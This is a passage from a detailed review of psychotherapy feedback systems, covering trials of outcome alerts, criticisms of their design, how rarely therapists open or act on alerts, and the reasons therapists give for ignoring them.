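| PHQ-9 at the start | 14.5 | 15.5 |
| PHQ-9 at the last session | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| GAD-7 at the start | 13.8 | 14.3 |
| GAD-7 at the last session | 10.1 | 11.3 |
| Reliably improved | 60.8% | 52.0% |
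| Reliably deteriorated | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Dropped out | 24.6% | 24.8% |

The effect sizes were 0.23 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. After the researchers allowed for differences between therapists, the difference in deterioration was statistically significant but the difference in reliable improvement was not. On the raw figures, the alert system prevented one deterioration for every 21 or 22 flagged patients, though a simple calculation gives a range of about 13 to 65. That range would be wider if it allowed for patients sharing therapists. Putting flagged patients first in supervision doesn't seem to have harmed the others. Among unflagged patients, five of 498 in the alert group deteriorated, against eight of 447 controls.

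The effect size of 0.23 overstates the benefit because it compares only final scores. Flagged controls finished 1.6 points worse on the PHQ-9, but they were already about 1.0 point worse before treatment began. After adjusting for starting severity, number of sessions and differences between therapists, the researchers' main statistical model gives a gap of about 0.8 points for patients flagged for depression and 0.5 points for those flagged for anxiety, equivalent to effect sizes of roughly 0.12 and 0.09. The significant result in that model (p = 0.012 for depression) concerns a slightly different question, whether alerts made more difference to flagged patients than to unflagged ones.

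The deterioration result is more reliable. A patient who starts at 15 on the PHQ-9 has less room to get six points worse than one who starts at 14, so the imbalance probably reduced the measured deterioration among the controls. The researchers also adjusted for starting severity when they calculated the odds ratio for deterioration, 1.73.

The trial found no overall effect, but it didn't rule one out. Differences between therapists accounted for about 11% of the variation in final scores, and the researchers had planned for 5%. Patients who share a therapist tend to have similar scores, so by a standard formula the 2,233 patients provided about as much information on the overall difference as 550 unrelated patients would have. The raw difference in final PHQ-9 scores across all patients was 0.17, close to the pooled estimate from 58 studies. A trial of this size could easily miss a true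 effect that small.

Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their therapists had volunteered, and may have been keener on feedback than their colleagues. The team had no objective data on whether therapists discussed red signals with patients or supervisors, so the trial shows what happened when therapists had the alerts and training, however they used them. It can't separate the effect of the signal from that of the training or supervision. The team took the last measurement at the final session, so the trial doesn't show whether the benefit lasted.

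De Jong and colleagues found only four studies with usable follow-up data. The average effect across these studies was 0.18, which was not statistically significant, and it fell to 0.09 without one trial of couples therapy.

### Can the trials be trusted?

Criticisms of feedback trials have changed little over the years. The 2026 trial protocol *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders* lists several, including outcome measures that are not independent of the monitoring, samples too small for the expected effects, and a lack of proof that therapists used the feedback as intended. Critics also point out that developers often test their own systems, and that researchers identify flagged patients only after the trial has begun.

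**Most studies use the same questionnaire for feedback and for measuring outcomes.** A patient who has discussed her score with her therapist every week may lower it to please the therapist, or may simply pay more attention to the things it asks about. In the 2021 analysis, studies that used one questionnaire for both purposes averaged an effect of 0.19, and those with a separate outcome measure averaged 0.08. The difference was only just significant, but a comparison within the PCOMS studies is more telling. The PCOMS wellbeing scale, which patients often complete with the therapist in the room, showed an effect of 0.35, while other questionnaires in the same studies showed 0.15.

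Shimokawa and colleagues reply that a second questionnaire isn't practical in ordinary clinics. Patients usually decide for themselves when to stop, often without warning, so the last session's score may be the only final score available. They add that the OQ-45 generally agrees with other common measures about who has changed. The PCOMS scale may also be more sensitive to real change than longer forms. The English trial partly addresses the problem, because its patients also filled in a scale of how much their problems interfered with work and social life, which played no part in the red signal. The effect for flagged patients on that scale was 0.22. But like the figures for depression and anxiety, this one compares only final scores, and the control group started slightly worse.

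**Most trials are too small.** The median study in the 2021 analysis had 184 patients. A trial needs about 1,400 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15, and more when patients share therapists. With 184 patients, a trial can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or larger. Significant results from small trials tend to be overestimates, and if disappointing trials stay unpublished, the average is inflated.

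Pooling the trials solves the first problem, and there is little sign of the second. De Jong and colleagues found no statistical evidence of missing studies, and calculated that it would take 3,695 unpublished studies with no effect to make their result non-significant. That calculation is good evidence that the effect isn't zero, but it can't show whether the true figure is 0.15 or 0.08. They rated 31% of the randomised trials as having a high risk of bias, but studies with a low risk averaged a larger effect (0.20) than the rest (0.15).

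Lambert has a stake in the OQ system, and developers of other systems have also run many of the trials of their own systems. Studies with a developer among the authors found an average effect of 0.21, compared with 0.12 for those without. The gap could be due to chance (p = 0.13), although de Jong and colleagues write that developer involvement did make a difference among flagged patients. The gap need not reflect bias, since developers may train therapists more thoroughly and make sure they use the system. The average effect in studies without developers was still significantly above zero.

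The English trial is less independent than it appears, because three of its authors worked in the University of York department that developed its alert software. They declared no competing interests.

*Enhancing the effect of psychotherapy through systematic client feedback* (Bovendeerd, de Jong and colleagues, 2021) reports a Dutch trial designed to address the criticisms about both questionnaires and developers. It studied 1,733 patients at four outpatient centres that offered brief therapy. Two centres added PCOMS, which showed a red arrow when a patient's score had stalled or fallen since the previous session, and the other two continued as usual. The researchers had no stake in PCOMS and measured outcomes with a separate questionnaire, the OQ-45. After a year, patients at the PCOMS centres had improved by 24.9 points, compared with 19.6 at the others, an effect size of about 0.2.

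The details make this reply to the critics less convincing than it looks. Only 206 of the 792 patients who could have had PCOMS (26%) received it as planned. When the researchers left out the others, the advantage grew only from 5.25 to 5.54 points. If feedback had caused the gain, the advantage should have grown much more. A simpler explanation is that the two PCOMS centres did better for some other reason, which randomising only four centres can't rule out. But the centres' results had been similar the year before. Most of the patients left out had also used PCOMS once or twice, and their therapists had received the same training as everyone else at the PCOMS centres, which may have changed how they worked.

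**Patients get the label "not on track" after randomisation.** Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but the flagged patients in each group may still differ. Feedback might keep some patients from ever being flagged, leaving only the hardest cases among those flagged in that group, which would make alerts look worse than they are. Or patients who expect to discuss their scores might answer more frankly, so that the software flags milder cases, which would make alerts look better than they are.

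The best defence of comparing only flagged patients is that therapists have had no warning about a patient before the first red signal, so the label should mostly reflect how the patient would have fared anyway. This defence is incomplete for the English trial, because its trained therapists reviewed graphs with patients from early on. The two groups had the same proportion of flagged patients, but the flagged controls started a full point worse on the PHQ-9 than the flagged patients in the other group. The gap between the groups as a whole was less than half a point. In Lambert's trials, flagged patients in the two groups had similar starting scores.

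Researchers may also report results for flagged patients only when those results are favourable. De Jong and colleagues checked whether studies with disappointing overall results were more likely to report on flagged patients, and found no sign that they were. Comparing all patients avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who was flagged, and it gives an effect of about 0.15. A cleaner test would randomise patients when the software first flags them, as Lambert's group did in its last two trials to test clinical support tools.

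A new Italian trial uses separate questionnaires for alerts and outcomes. *OutProFeed-Italy* (Compare, La Tona and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to randomise 182 therapists, with about 546 patients, to three groups. One group carries on as usual, one sees patients' scores without further help, and one gets alerts with training, advice and supervision. An alert is triggered when a patient's score on a ten-question distress form worsens by at least 6 points between sessions, or when the patient's rating of the relationship with the therapist falls. The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 measure the outcome, with a follow-up three months after treatment. The team expected to finish collecting data around March 2026. They based the sample size on an expected effect of 0.27, so if the true effect is closer to 0.15, the trial may well find no significant difference even if the alerts help.

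## How often did therapists look at the alerts and act on them?

In the trials that checked, about a third to a half of therapists did nothing with the feedback. In clinics that got only training and technical help, therapists opened a report for as few as 3% of sessions. Few researchers have recorded how often an alert changed a patient's treatment.

Alerts on their own seem to improve outcomes by about 0.12 standard deviations for patients who are not on track. If half the therapists never looked at the alerts, an alert that a therapist heeds might have twice that effect. But the therapists who looked may simply have been better therapists, in which case the effect of a heeded alert would be smaller than that.

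"Use" can mean several things. The therapist in the invented clinic might open the graph with the red signal, which the software would log. She might tell a researcher that she uses feedback, having looked at a few graphs over the year. Or she might change the man's treatment, which the software can't detect. She could do any one of these without the others.

Rates of use are hard to find even in trials. In *Process and Implementation Elements of Measurement Feedback Systems*, Rognstad, Engell and colleagues (2023) re-examined the 39 trials they had pooled earlier. Twelve of the reports contained nothing on how therapists used the system, and the researchers behind another nine said they had no procedure for monitoring it. The remaining trials gauged use from software logs, surveys or the researchers' own impressions. The team had planned to test whether more use was associated with larger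 effects, but did not because the measures were too different to compare.

### What the software recorded

Logs are the most objective evidence, and *Effects of Routine Feedback to Clinicians on Mental Health Outcomes of Youths* (Bickman, Kelley and colleagues, 2011) reports one of the first trials to keep them. The trial randomised 49 sites of an American company that treats young people at home, but 21 dropped out, leaving 28 sites in ten states and 340 young people aged 11 to 18. Clinicians at 13 sites could see a new report every week. It showed trends, flagged changes too large to be measurement error, and gave an alert if the young person's symptoms were among the most severe 25%. Clinicians at the other 15 sites got a report only every 90 days. Half the young people left the system within about three months, so many in the 90-day group finished before their clinician received a report.

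The software logged a report as viewed only when the clinician clicked a button at the bottom of the page to indicate whether they agreed with it, so a clinician who read the report without clicking would not have been counted. By that measure, a third of the clinicians with weekly reports never viewed one. An assistant also had to type in the paper questionnaires, so the median report was ready nine days after the session, often too late for the next one.

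Young people at the weekly sites still improved faster. The effect was 0.18 on their own ratings, 0.24 on their clinicians' and 0.27 on their caregivers'. When the researchers accounted for how many of the reports each clinician had viewed, the effect rose to 0.27 on the young people's ratings and 0.40 on the clinicians', but didn't change on the caregivers'.

Dilution alone would produce a rise of roughly that size. If the reports do nothing for the patients of the third of clinicians who never open them, the effect among the other patients should be about one and a half times the overall figure. An overall effect of 0.18 would become 0.27, and 0.24 would become 0.36. The effect on caregivers' ratings doesn't fit this pattern, since it should have risen to about 0.40. The largest rise was in the clinicians' ratings, which are the least independent of the reports, because a clinician who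 has just read that a patient is improving may well rate that patient as improved.

A second trial by Bickman's group, with 257 young people at two outpatient clinics, compared feedback every six months with feedback as soon as anyone entered data (Bickman, Douglas and colleagues, 2015, *Implementing a Measurement Feedback System*). Only one clinic, Clinic R, had better results with quick feedback, and only on the clinicians' own ratings. Clinicians there filled in questionnaires and viewed feedback about 50% more than those at the other, Clinic U. At Clinic R, more use was also associated with more improvement, on both the clinicians' and the young people's ratings.

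The agency that ran both clinics required their staff to take part. About midway through the project, it ordered them to use the system for every eligible case and made the data part of staff performance reviews. Staff at the two clinics still used the system to very different degrees. Clinic R did better, but this comparison can't establish that it did so because its staff looked at the feedback, since the clinics differ in many ways and the sample size is effectively two.

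Getting the questionnaires completed is often easier than getting therapists to look at the alerts and act on them. Jensen-Doss's *The role of measurement-based care in supporting communication and clinical decision-making* reports a trial at 19 American community clinics with 196 adolescents and 174 clinicians, so most clinicians had only one patient in the study. Two of the three groups used the OQ software, one with the clinicians' usual treatment and the other with a structured treatment for emotional disorders.

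| | Usual treatment with feedback | Structured treatment with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a questionnaire | 90.8% | 90.3% |
| Reports that the clinician opened | 73.3% | 50.9% |
| Sessions with an opened report (the two multiplied) | about 67% | about 46% |

These are high rates, and the clinicians had expert consultation on their cases, which most clinics don't provide. Clinicians delivering the structured treatment opened far fewer reports, possibly because the new treatment already took up their attention. Clinicians giving usual treatment reported sharing the data with the young person in 34.6% of sessions and with a caregiver in 27.4%. Jensen-Doss found limited evidence that the feedback influenced what clinicians did. Casline and colleagues (2023) reported that clinicians used feedback data in about a fifth of sessions.

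The most recent logs come from clinics that had less help. Between 2020 and 2022, a trial at 21 youth clinics in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada gave every clinic free access to the OQ software, a day of training, two booster sessions and technical support. Half the clinics also got a programme for their managers, which a later section covers. The clinics without it are a better guide to what happens when a service simply buys a system and trains its staff.

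Williams, Ehrhart and colleagues (2024), in *Improving measurement-based care implementation in youth mental health through organizational leadership*, explain how the team scored use:

- completion rate = questionnaires filled in ÷ sessions attended
- viewing rate = reports opened ÷ questionnaires filled in
- fidelity = completion rate × viewing rate = reports opened ÷ sessions attended

Williams, Marcus and colleagues (2024) found 3.4% fidelity in clinics that received training alone, in *Randomized Trial of an Organizational Implementation Strategy to Improve Measurement-Based Care Fidelity*. Patients attended about ten sessions in six months on average, so clinicians opened roughly one report for every three patients. In the clinics whose managers got the extra programme, fidelity was 23.1%, or a little over two reports per patient.

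Williams, Aarons and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a leadership-focused implementation strategy on uptake of digital measurement-based care*, used 33 months of clinic-wide logs to count how many young people at each clinic filled in a questionnaire each month, and how many had a clinician who opened at least one of their reports. Their figures imply that, about a year into the trial, a typical clinic with training alone had fewer than four young people a month filling in a questionnaire, and one or two whose clinician opened a report. These clinics had each treated about 330 young people in the year before the trial. In another analysis of the trial, *Testing normalization process theory in a randomized trial of mental health clinics*, Williams, Choy-Brown and colleagues (2026) counted a clinic as having kept the system going if one young person filled in one questionnaire in a month.

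The pandemic began soon after the training, which probably reduced use of the reports. The software did not record what clinicians did after opening a report, so 23.1% is an upper limit on how often the logged reports guided a session.

### What therapists said they did

Therapists' own reports of whether they used the feedback vary widely, partly because of which therapists were asked. Rognstad and colleagues found two trials in which about half the therapists said they had not used it, three in which about a third had no contact with it, and two in which 72% and 89% reported using it. Therapists in a Norwegian trial, most of whom had volunteered, rated their own use at 4.47 out of 5.

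The most informative of these trials is in *A chance for change* (2012), the doctoral thesis of de Jong, who also led the large 2021 meta-analysis. The trial randomised 544 patients at two Dutch mental health organisations to feedback or no feedback, and the analysis covers 413 of them, treated by 57 therapists. Therapists received an emailed report after sessions 1, 3 and 5 and then after every fifth session. It showed a graph of OQ-45 scores, with improvement in green and worsening in red, but no expected curve or warning signal, so therapists had to spot for themselves that a patient was off track. The researchers later classified patients as off track if they had worsened by at least 14 points at any time, which applied to 67 patients (16%).

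Feedback made no significant difference overall or for off-track patients as a group. The researchers then split the therapists by whether they said they had used it. The researchers had planned to ask about each patient, but the questionnaire software failed, so after the trial they emailed each therapist a yes-or-no question about whether they had used the feedback, and asked how. Only 46% said they had used it. These therapists had discussed scores with patients, set homework, or ended therapy once a patient had improved enough. Ending therapy for that reason is a sensible use of a progress graph, but it isn't a response to deterioration.

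Feedback did help off-track patients whose therapists reported using it. In the fitted model, an off-track patient typically got about 10 points worse on the OQ-45 between the first session and the tenth. With feedback and a therapist who reported using it, the patient got about 2.6 points worse.

The evidence for this is thin. The effect was only just significant (an estimate of −10.8 with a standard error of 5.2). If off-track patients were spread evenly, only about 20 of the 67 were both in the feedback group and with a therapist who reported using the feedback. Therapists were also asked at the end, when they knew how their patients had done. A therapist whose patient had improved after a talk about the graph would be likely to remember using it. De Jong argues that a wish to please the researchers can't have distorted the answers much, since half the therapists admitted to not using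 the feedback. That is a fair point, but it doesn't address selective memory.

Therapists may have ignored the Dutch reports because they contained no alerts, but Simon, Harris and Lambert (2012) had a similar problem with Lambert's fuller system. They tested it at a hospital outpatient clinic where therapists had heavy caseloads and seemed demoralised by reorganisation. According to de Jong's summary, the effects were much smaller than in the group's earlier trials, and feedback worked for only half the therapists. However, results for individual therapists are noisy. When each has only a few patients with feedback and a few without, some will seem to get no benefit from feedback even if it helps everyone equally.

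### When therapists followed the advice

Whether therapists change treatment in response to alerts is harder to study, because researchers need to know what the therapist would otherwise have done. One solution is for the software to make a specific recommendation. *Prospective evaluation of a clinical decision support system in psychological therapy* (Lutz, Deisenhofer and colleagues, 2021) tested such a system at a clinic for cognitive behavioural therapy. In the study, 538 therapist-patient pairs were randomised, 335 with access to the system and 203 without.

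The system recommended a strategy for the first ten sessions, which could be problem-solving, work on the patient's motivation, or a mixture. Later, it gave feedback on progress, with problem-solving tools for patients at risk of a bad outcome. The feedback had no effect on average, but patients did better by about 0.3 standard deviations when their therapists followed the recommended strategy.

The 0.3 applies to the advice given at the start of treatment, before any patient could have deteriorated, so it does not measure the value of acting on an alert. The trial's best evidence on alerts is that feedback worked better for therapists who rated it as useful. But therapists may have rated it as useful because their patients did well with it.

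### Did using the feedback cause the benefit?

In several of these trials, patients did better when their therapists used the feedback more. But therapists chose whether to look, and that choice could be related to their patients' progress in other ways. The association alone therefore doesn't show that using the feedback causes benefit, or that services should push therapists to use it.

Bickman and colleagues raise the possibility that better therapists look at feedback more often, which could explain their dose-response result. De Jong's data give this only mixed support. Before de Jong's trial, therapists rated how committed they were to using feedback, and the more committed ones were more likely to report using it later. Among patients without feedback, those with more committed therapists improved faster, which fits the idea that keen therapists are better therapists. But patients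 with feedback improved more slowly if their therapist was more committed. De Jong calls this strange and has no firm explanation.

The Dutch trial allowed a more direct check because it randomised patients, so the same therapist could have some patients with feedback and others without. If therapists who said yes were simply better, their patients without feedback should have done well too. The published model has no separate term for those patients. The researchers dropped terms that did not improve the fit, which suggests that the difference was not large, but with so few off-track patients they could easily have missed it.

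Therapists may also use the reports more with easier patients. A patient who comes every week and fills in every form gives the therapist more reports to look at, and is probably more likely to get better anyway. This matters less when researchers measure the share of reports opened instead of the number, as Bickman's group did, because a patient with few reports can still have a high share. But a therapist may well lose interest in a patient who keeps missing sessions and open a smaller share of that patient's reports.

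The bias can also make feedback look less useful than it is. If therapists turn to feedback when they are worried, the patients with the most use will include many who were going to do badly anyway. An article from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes a study, mainly of private practices, in which clinicians were more likely to use the questionnaires with patients who had more severe problems at the start. The study still found better outcomes with more frequent use, which is mildly encouraging.

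More use doesn't always go with more benefit. In the Dutch trial of PCOMS, counting only the patients who received the system as planned hardly increased its advantage. Rognstad and colleagues mention another trial, by Janse and colleagues, in which patients whose therapists used the system more had shorter treatments, but their symptoms didn't improve significantly more.

Trials that randomise patients or therapists to feedback measure the effect of offering it, including to therapists who ignore it. To measure the effect of using it, researchers need to randomise something that changes how much therapists use it. The trial with the managers' programme comes close. Every clinic had the same software, and researchers randomly chose which ones got the help that raised use from 3.4% to 23.1%. Over six months, young people at those clinics improved more by their caregivers' ratings, with an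 effect of 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.58). Caregivers and clinicians didn't know which group their clinic was in.

This is better evidence than any comparison of keen and reluctant therapists, but the effect of 0.31 standard deviations is suspiciously large. The programme raised the share of sessions with an opened report by about 20 percentage points. If opened reports produced the whole gain, and the benefit grew in proportion to use, then opening one after every session would have an effect of 0.31 ÷ 0.197, or about 1.6 standard deviations. That is about ten times the average effect of feedback across 58 studies. More likely, the 0.31 is too high by chance, or the programme improved care in some other way, such as by making the clinics better run. The same calculation using the lower end of the confidence interval gives a more believable 0.2.

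A sharper test would take place within one service where every therapist has the same alerts. The first time the software flagged a patient, a computer would randomly assign either an ordinary red signal or one that the therapist has to discuss with a supervisor within a week. The same therapists would treat patients in both groups, so differences in skill would largely cancel out, and the random assignment would balance how ill the patients were. Nobody would lose access to an alert. The researchers would log which reports therapists opened, have independent raters read the notes for changes of plan, and measure outcomes with a different questionnaire from the one that triggers the alert.

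In such a trial, therapists might apply what they learn in supervision to their other patients, which would make the difference between groups look smaller. And an hour with a supervisor could help a patient even if the therapist had never seen the score, so the trial would test the alert and supervision together.

### What the losses do to an average

An invented example shows how much unused alerts could matter. Suppose 1,000 patients are getting worse and a therapist who responds well to an alert can improve a patient's outcome by 0.5 standard deviations. The shares below are also invented, though the first two are close to those in Jensen-Doss's usual-treatment group.

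| Step | Share who get past it | Patients left | Average effect if nothing more went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient fills in the questionnaire | 90% | 900 | 0.45 |
| The therapist opens the report | 70% | 630 | 0.32 |
| The therapist believes it and raises it with the patient | 50% | 315 | 0.16 |
| The therapist changes the treatment | 60% | 189 | 0.09 |

A response with an effect of 0.5 on each patient it reaches has an average effect of only 0.09 across all flagged patients. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5, a trial needs about 125 flagged patients. For 0.09, it needs about 3,500, and more if patients share therapists. If only a quarter of all patients are flagged and the others gain nothing, the average effect across all patients is about 0.02, which no trial in this field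 could detect.

The average would rise from 0.09 to only 0.12 if therapists opened 90% of reports instead of 70%, but to 0.17 if they brought up 90% of the opened reports with the patient instead of half. A service that tracks only how many questionnaires patients fill in would be measuring the step with the least room for improvement.

The example assumes that alerts go unused at random. If therapists mostly ignore alerts about patients who would have recovered anyway, the real loss is smaller. In the control arm of the English trial, about half the flagged patients showed reliable improvement even though their therapists never saw an alert, so a therapist who could identify those patients would lose little by ignoring their alerts.

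## Why do therapists set alerts aside?

Therapists who don't use feedback usually say that they have no time for it or that the score doesn't reflect what is happening in the session. Researchers have also measured therapists' attitudes with questionnaires, but most of these attitudes didn't predict anything. Of those that did, some were predictive in one trial but not in the next, and some don't match the reasons therapists give.

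### What a red signal can set off

Most researchers in this field start from feedback intervention theory, which the management researchers Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi proposed in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996). They pooled several hundred comparisons of people's performance with and without feedback, and found that feedback helped on average but made performance worse in more than a third of the comparisons. They think feedback helps most when it keeps people's attention on the task, and less when it makes them wonder whether they are any good at their job.

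Someone who gets feedback compares it with a goal and tries to close any gap. They can work harder, lower the goal or decide the feedback is wrong. According to de Jong's summary of the theory, people who feel sure of their ability tend to work harder, and people who feel unsure of it tend to lower the goal.

Riemer and Bickman adapted the theory for clinicians as contextualized feedback intervention theory. In their version, the gap changes nothing unless the therapist pays attention to the feedback and accepts it as valid. The trial protocol *Effective components of feedback from Routine Outcome Monitoring (ROM)* includes two further conditions, that the therapist is committed to the goal and feels at least minimally capable of reaching it.

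The therapist in the invented clinic has four minutes and a red signal for a man whose depression score has risen from 13 to 19. Several things could happen next:

- She sees no gap. Her goal for this month is that he talks about his father, and he is doing that.
- She rejects the message. He has had a bad week, and people often feel worse when they start on a painful subject.
- She lowers the goal. Depression like his doesn't lift quickly, she decides, and keeping him in treatment until spring would be a good result.
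- Her attention turns to herself. She spends the session wondering whether her supervisor has seen the graph.
- She tries harder. She shows him the graph, asks what has changed and takes the case to supervision. Or she tries harder at the same thing and adds a session on his father.

The software would log an opened report in every case, and in most of them the treatment would go on as before.

A theory with this many branches can fit almost any result. De Jong calls the contextualized version complex and largely untested. A proper test would record what therapists thought each time they saw a signal. Lucock and colleagues came closest when they asked therapists in the two NHS services to fill in a short form after each report. Therapists agreed with the report's picture of the patient's progress on 81% of the 142 completed forms, so disbelief was not the main problem.

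But when the signal was red, therapists tended to be less likely to discuss the report with the patient or find it helpful. If a gap between goal and result drives action, red signals should have prompted the most discussion. Lucock and colleagues speculate that therapists may be uncomfortable with bad news. Only 26 of the 202 courses of therapy in their analysis had a red signal, so the pattern depends on few forms.

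### What researchers have measured

Four studies compared therapists' attitudes with their patients' outcomes. De Jong's 57 therapists filled in questionnaires before their trial began. *Exploring therapist characteristics as potential moderators of the effects of client feedback* (Janse, Veerkamp and colleagues, 2023) combined two other Dutch studies, with 38 therapists and 843 clients. Each therapist had used PCOMS with some clients and only a symptom questionnaire every fifth session with others.

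Delgadillo, Nissen-Lie and colleagues (2024), in *An examination of therapists' professional characteristics as moderators of the effect*, analysed the 67 therapists in the English trial who had treated at least four patients, 1,835 patients in all. Bovendeerd, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of therapist characteristics on the use and outcome*, questioned the 12 therapists at the two PCOMS centres in their trial.

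| Therapist's attitude | de Jong | Janse and colleagues | Delgadillo and colleagues | Bovendeerd and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts own view of their work over other people's | Patients improved more slowly, with or without feedback | No link | No link | No link |
| Wants other people's view of their work | No link | No link | Patients did worse without alerts, but not with them | Scale unreliable |
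| Confident in own skills | Patients did better, but only with feedback | Clients did worse, but only without frequent feedback | No link | No link |
| Thinks the feedback is valid | No link | No link | Not measured | Used it more; no link with outcomes |
| Committed to using it | Used it more; patients did better without feedback and worse with it | No link with symptoms | Not measured | Measured together with validity |

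Most of the table covers patient outcomes. Only de Jong, and Bovendeerd and colleagues, tested which therapists used the feedback, which is more direct evidence on why alerts go unused. The evidence on lack of time, fear of being judged and not knowing what to do comes mainly from what therapists have told researchers.

### Trust in their own judgement

The obvious explanation is that therapists trust their own judgment more than the questionnaire. Psychologists call this preference internal feedback propensity and measure it with questions such as whether people's own opinion of their work matters more to them than anyone else's. In de Jong's trial, patients whose therapists scored one standard deviation above average on this scale improved about 2 points less on the OQ-45 by the tenth session.

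But their patients without feedback also improved more slowly, and the trait did not predict whether therapists used the reports, so it doesn't explain why the reports went unused. Neither Janse and colleagues nor Delgadillo and colleagues found the same link with outcomes. The English researchers also asked therapists how far they relied on "gut instinct", and the answers predicted nothing.

Even so, the test by Hannan and colleagues suggests that therapists don't judge their patients well. A therapist can value outside opinions and still feel sure that a particular patient is improving. In Lucock and colleagues' survey, only 3 of 15 therapists agreed that the feedback had identified something they weren't already aware of. If the others were right that they already knew, they lost little by ignoring it. But most of the therapists in Hatfield and colleagues' study had written nothing in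 their notes about the decline, so there is some reason to doubt therapists who feel they already knew.

Surprise may matter a good deal. Janse and colleagues cite a 2014 thesis in which Chow found that client feedback improved outcomes only when its content surprised the therapist.

### Confidence, and whether alerts correct it

In de Jong's trial, patients with feedback improved more when their therapist was more confident. By session ten, having a therapist one standard deviation above average in confidence was associated with about 3 more points of improvement on the OQ-45. Without feedback, the therapist's confidence made no detectable difference. De Jong suggests that less confident therapists may find it harder to face bad news about their work.

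Janse and colleagues also found that feedback helped confident therapists more, but they think it did so by correcting those therapists' inflated view of their own work. With only occasional monitoring, confident therapists had worse results than their colleagues, and frequent feedback removed the disadvantage. Highly confident therapists estimated that 83.8% of their clients had recovered, when 51.9% had. Therapists with low confidence estimated 66.7%, when the true figure was 55.0%.

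Part of both gaps may come from the wording of the question. The researchers asked therapists how many clients had reliably improved, then compared the answers with a stricter standard that also required a client to reach the healthy range. That wouldn't explain why the confident group's estimates were so much further off, but the study had 38 therapists, so each group probably had only about six people.

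Frequent feedback seemed to worsen the least confident therapists' results, perhaps by making them more insecure. Clinics should take that possibility seriously, but in the English trial, which had more therapists and patients, confidence made no difference. The two Dutch results also fit both explanations, since feedback would help both a therapist who copes well with bad news and one who badly needs to hear it.

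A trial described by de Jong and colleagues is more direct evidence that alerts can correct optimism. At sessions one, five and ten, therapists rated each patient's chances of reliably improving by the end of therapy. Therapists without feedback were too optimistic at all three sessions. Those who got progress reports without warnings were just as optimistic, but their ratings were more accurate because their patients did better. Only therapists who got both warnings and clinical support tools had lowered their expectations by session ten, and their patients did better too.

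So some therapists do take in the warnings. Lower expectations could also mean that they had lowered the goal, but the better outcomes make that less likely. The trial can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the tools. Session ten is also too late for treatments as short as those in the English trial.

### Doubts about the questionnaire

In Bovendeerd and colleagues' study, therapists at one centre used PCOMS regularly with 7% of their patients on average, and therapists at the other did so with 68%. Every therapist at the second centre used it more often than any therapist at the first. Therapists at the low-use centre also rated its validity lower, at 3.17 out of 5 compared with 3.63. In the researchers' model, each extra point on that scale multiplied the odds of use by 16.

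That figure is much less certain than it looks, because the calculation treats 504 patients as independent when 12 therapists made the decisions. Any other difference between the two centres could also explain it. Three of the eight therapists at the low-use centre had gone on long-term absence, and the others said in supervision that the extra work often kept them from using PCOMS. Yet in written comments at the end, they questioned whether PCOMS added anything, and none of them mentioned workload.

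Perhaps the therapists stopped using the alerts because they were overworked, and then came to think the alerts weren't worth using. The timing of the questionnaires fits this. Therapists' answers about validity didn't predict use when De Jong asked before the trial, but they did when Bovendeerd and colleagues asked afterwards.

Therapists often give specific reasons for their doubts in interviews. For *How therapists and patients need to develop a clinical feedback system* (2021), Moltu, McAleavey and colleagues held focus groups with ten Norwegian clinicians who had used a system called Norse Feedback. The clinicians said its questions on substance abuse missed real progress, because patients who had learned to cope better still scored very high if they answered honestly. They worried that this would demoralise both patient and therapist. One said that almost all his patients scored high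 on the suicide scale almost all the time, so the total was no use to him. He wanted to see when a patient's answer about losing control of their impulses jumped.

These clinicians had used the system with a range of patients, so their views can't be generalized to people who never opened it. Their complaints are still a good guide to why a therapist might accept alerts in principle but dismiss a particular one. Some therapists in the NHS services objected to calling patients "not on track" during trauma work or exposure therapy, when patients may feel worse for a while, and this objection will sometimes be right.

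### Fear of being judged

A red signal is about the patient, but a therapist can easily take it as a judgment of their own work. De Jong notes that therapists get no structured feedback on their performance after they qualify, and suggests that some may ignore the reports because they fear finding out that they aren't good at their job. The trial did not measure anxiety, so this is an interpretation.

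The Dutch managers were not allowed to see individual therapists' progress curves, to avoid defensive reactions, but more than half the therapists still didn't use the reports. So fear of managers can't be the whole explanation, though therapists may feel judged even when no manager sees their results.

Therapists' motivation may matter too. A later commentary, de Jong's *Challenges in the Implementation of Measurement Feedback Systems* (2015), cites research suggesting that feedback may not help therapists who are driven mainly by a wish to avoid failure. These therapists liked feedback more than others did, but their off-track patients improved more slowly. Bovendeerd and colleagues measured the same trait in a much smaller group of therapists and found no effect on use of feedback or outcomes.

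### Not knowing what to do next

Therapists can see from an alert that something is wrong, but not what. In an Argentine pilot study, *Implementation of a routine outcome monitoring and feedback system for psychotherapy*, four therapists asked for guidelines on interpreting the feedback, and one also wanted help explaining it to patients. A Norwegian clinician in Moltu and colleagues' study described depressed mood as an outcome he hoped to see improve, "but it is not what I work on directly in the sessions". A red signal based on a depression score doesn't show such a therapist what to work on.

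De Jong and colleagues cite recent research in which signals alone had no benefit and may have demoralised therapists who got no instructions on how to respond. This is consistent with the pooled results, where the effect for flagged patients was much larger when the system added clinical support tools. That difference is the best quantitative support for any of the reasons therapists give, although it reflects patients' outcomes, not whether therapists ignored the signal.

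Making more changes in response to feedback does not always help patients. Bovendeerd and colleagues summarise a 2015 study by Lutz's group, in which patients had the best outcomes when their therapists were satisfied with the feedback and made one specific change in response. Patients gained less when therapists made several changes, and had worse outcomes when therapists were dissatisfied with the feedback but made several changes anyway. However, therapists may have made several changes because the first one failed, so these patients may have been harder to treat.

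### Time, and the busiest therapists

Lack of time is the most familiar complaint. In a survey that included many of the therapists from de Jong's trial, respondents named it as an important barrier, along with competing tasks. Technical problems also discourage use. The NHS services' database crashed repeatedly, and some therapists said this put them off looking at the graphs. According to de Jong's commentary, clinicians in one of Bickman's trials named software problems as the main barrier.

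Lack of time can't be the only reason. De Jong cites Australian research from around 2000 in which 44% of therapists thought outcome monitoring was a waste of time, and two-thirds said they wouldn't use the feedback even if it were shown to improve outcomes. Therapists may be more used to questionnaires now.

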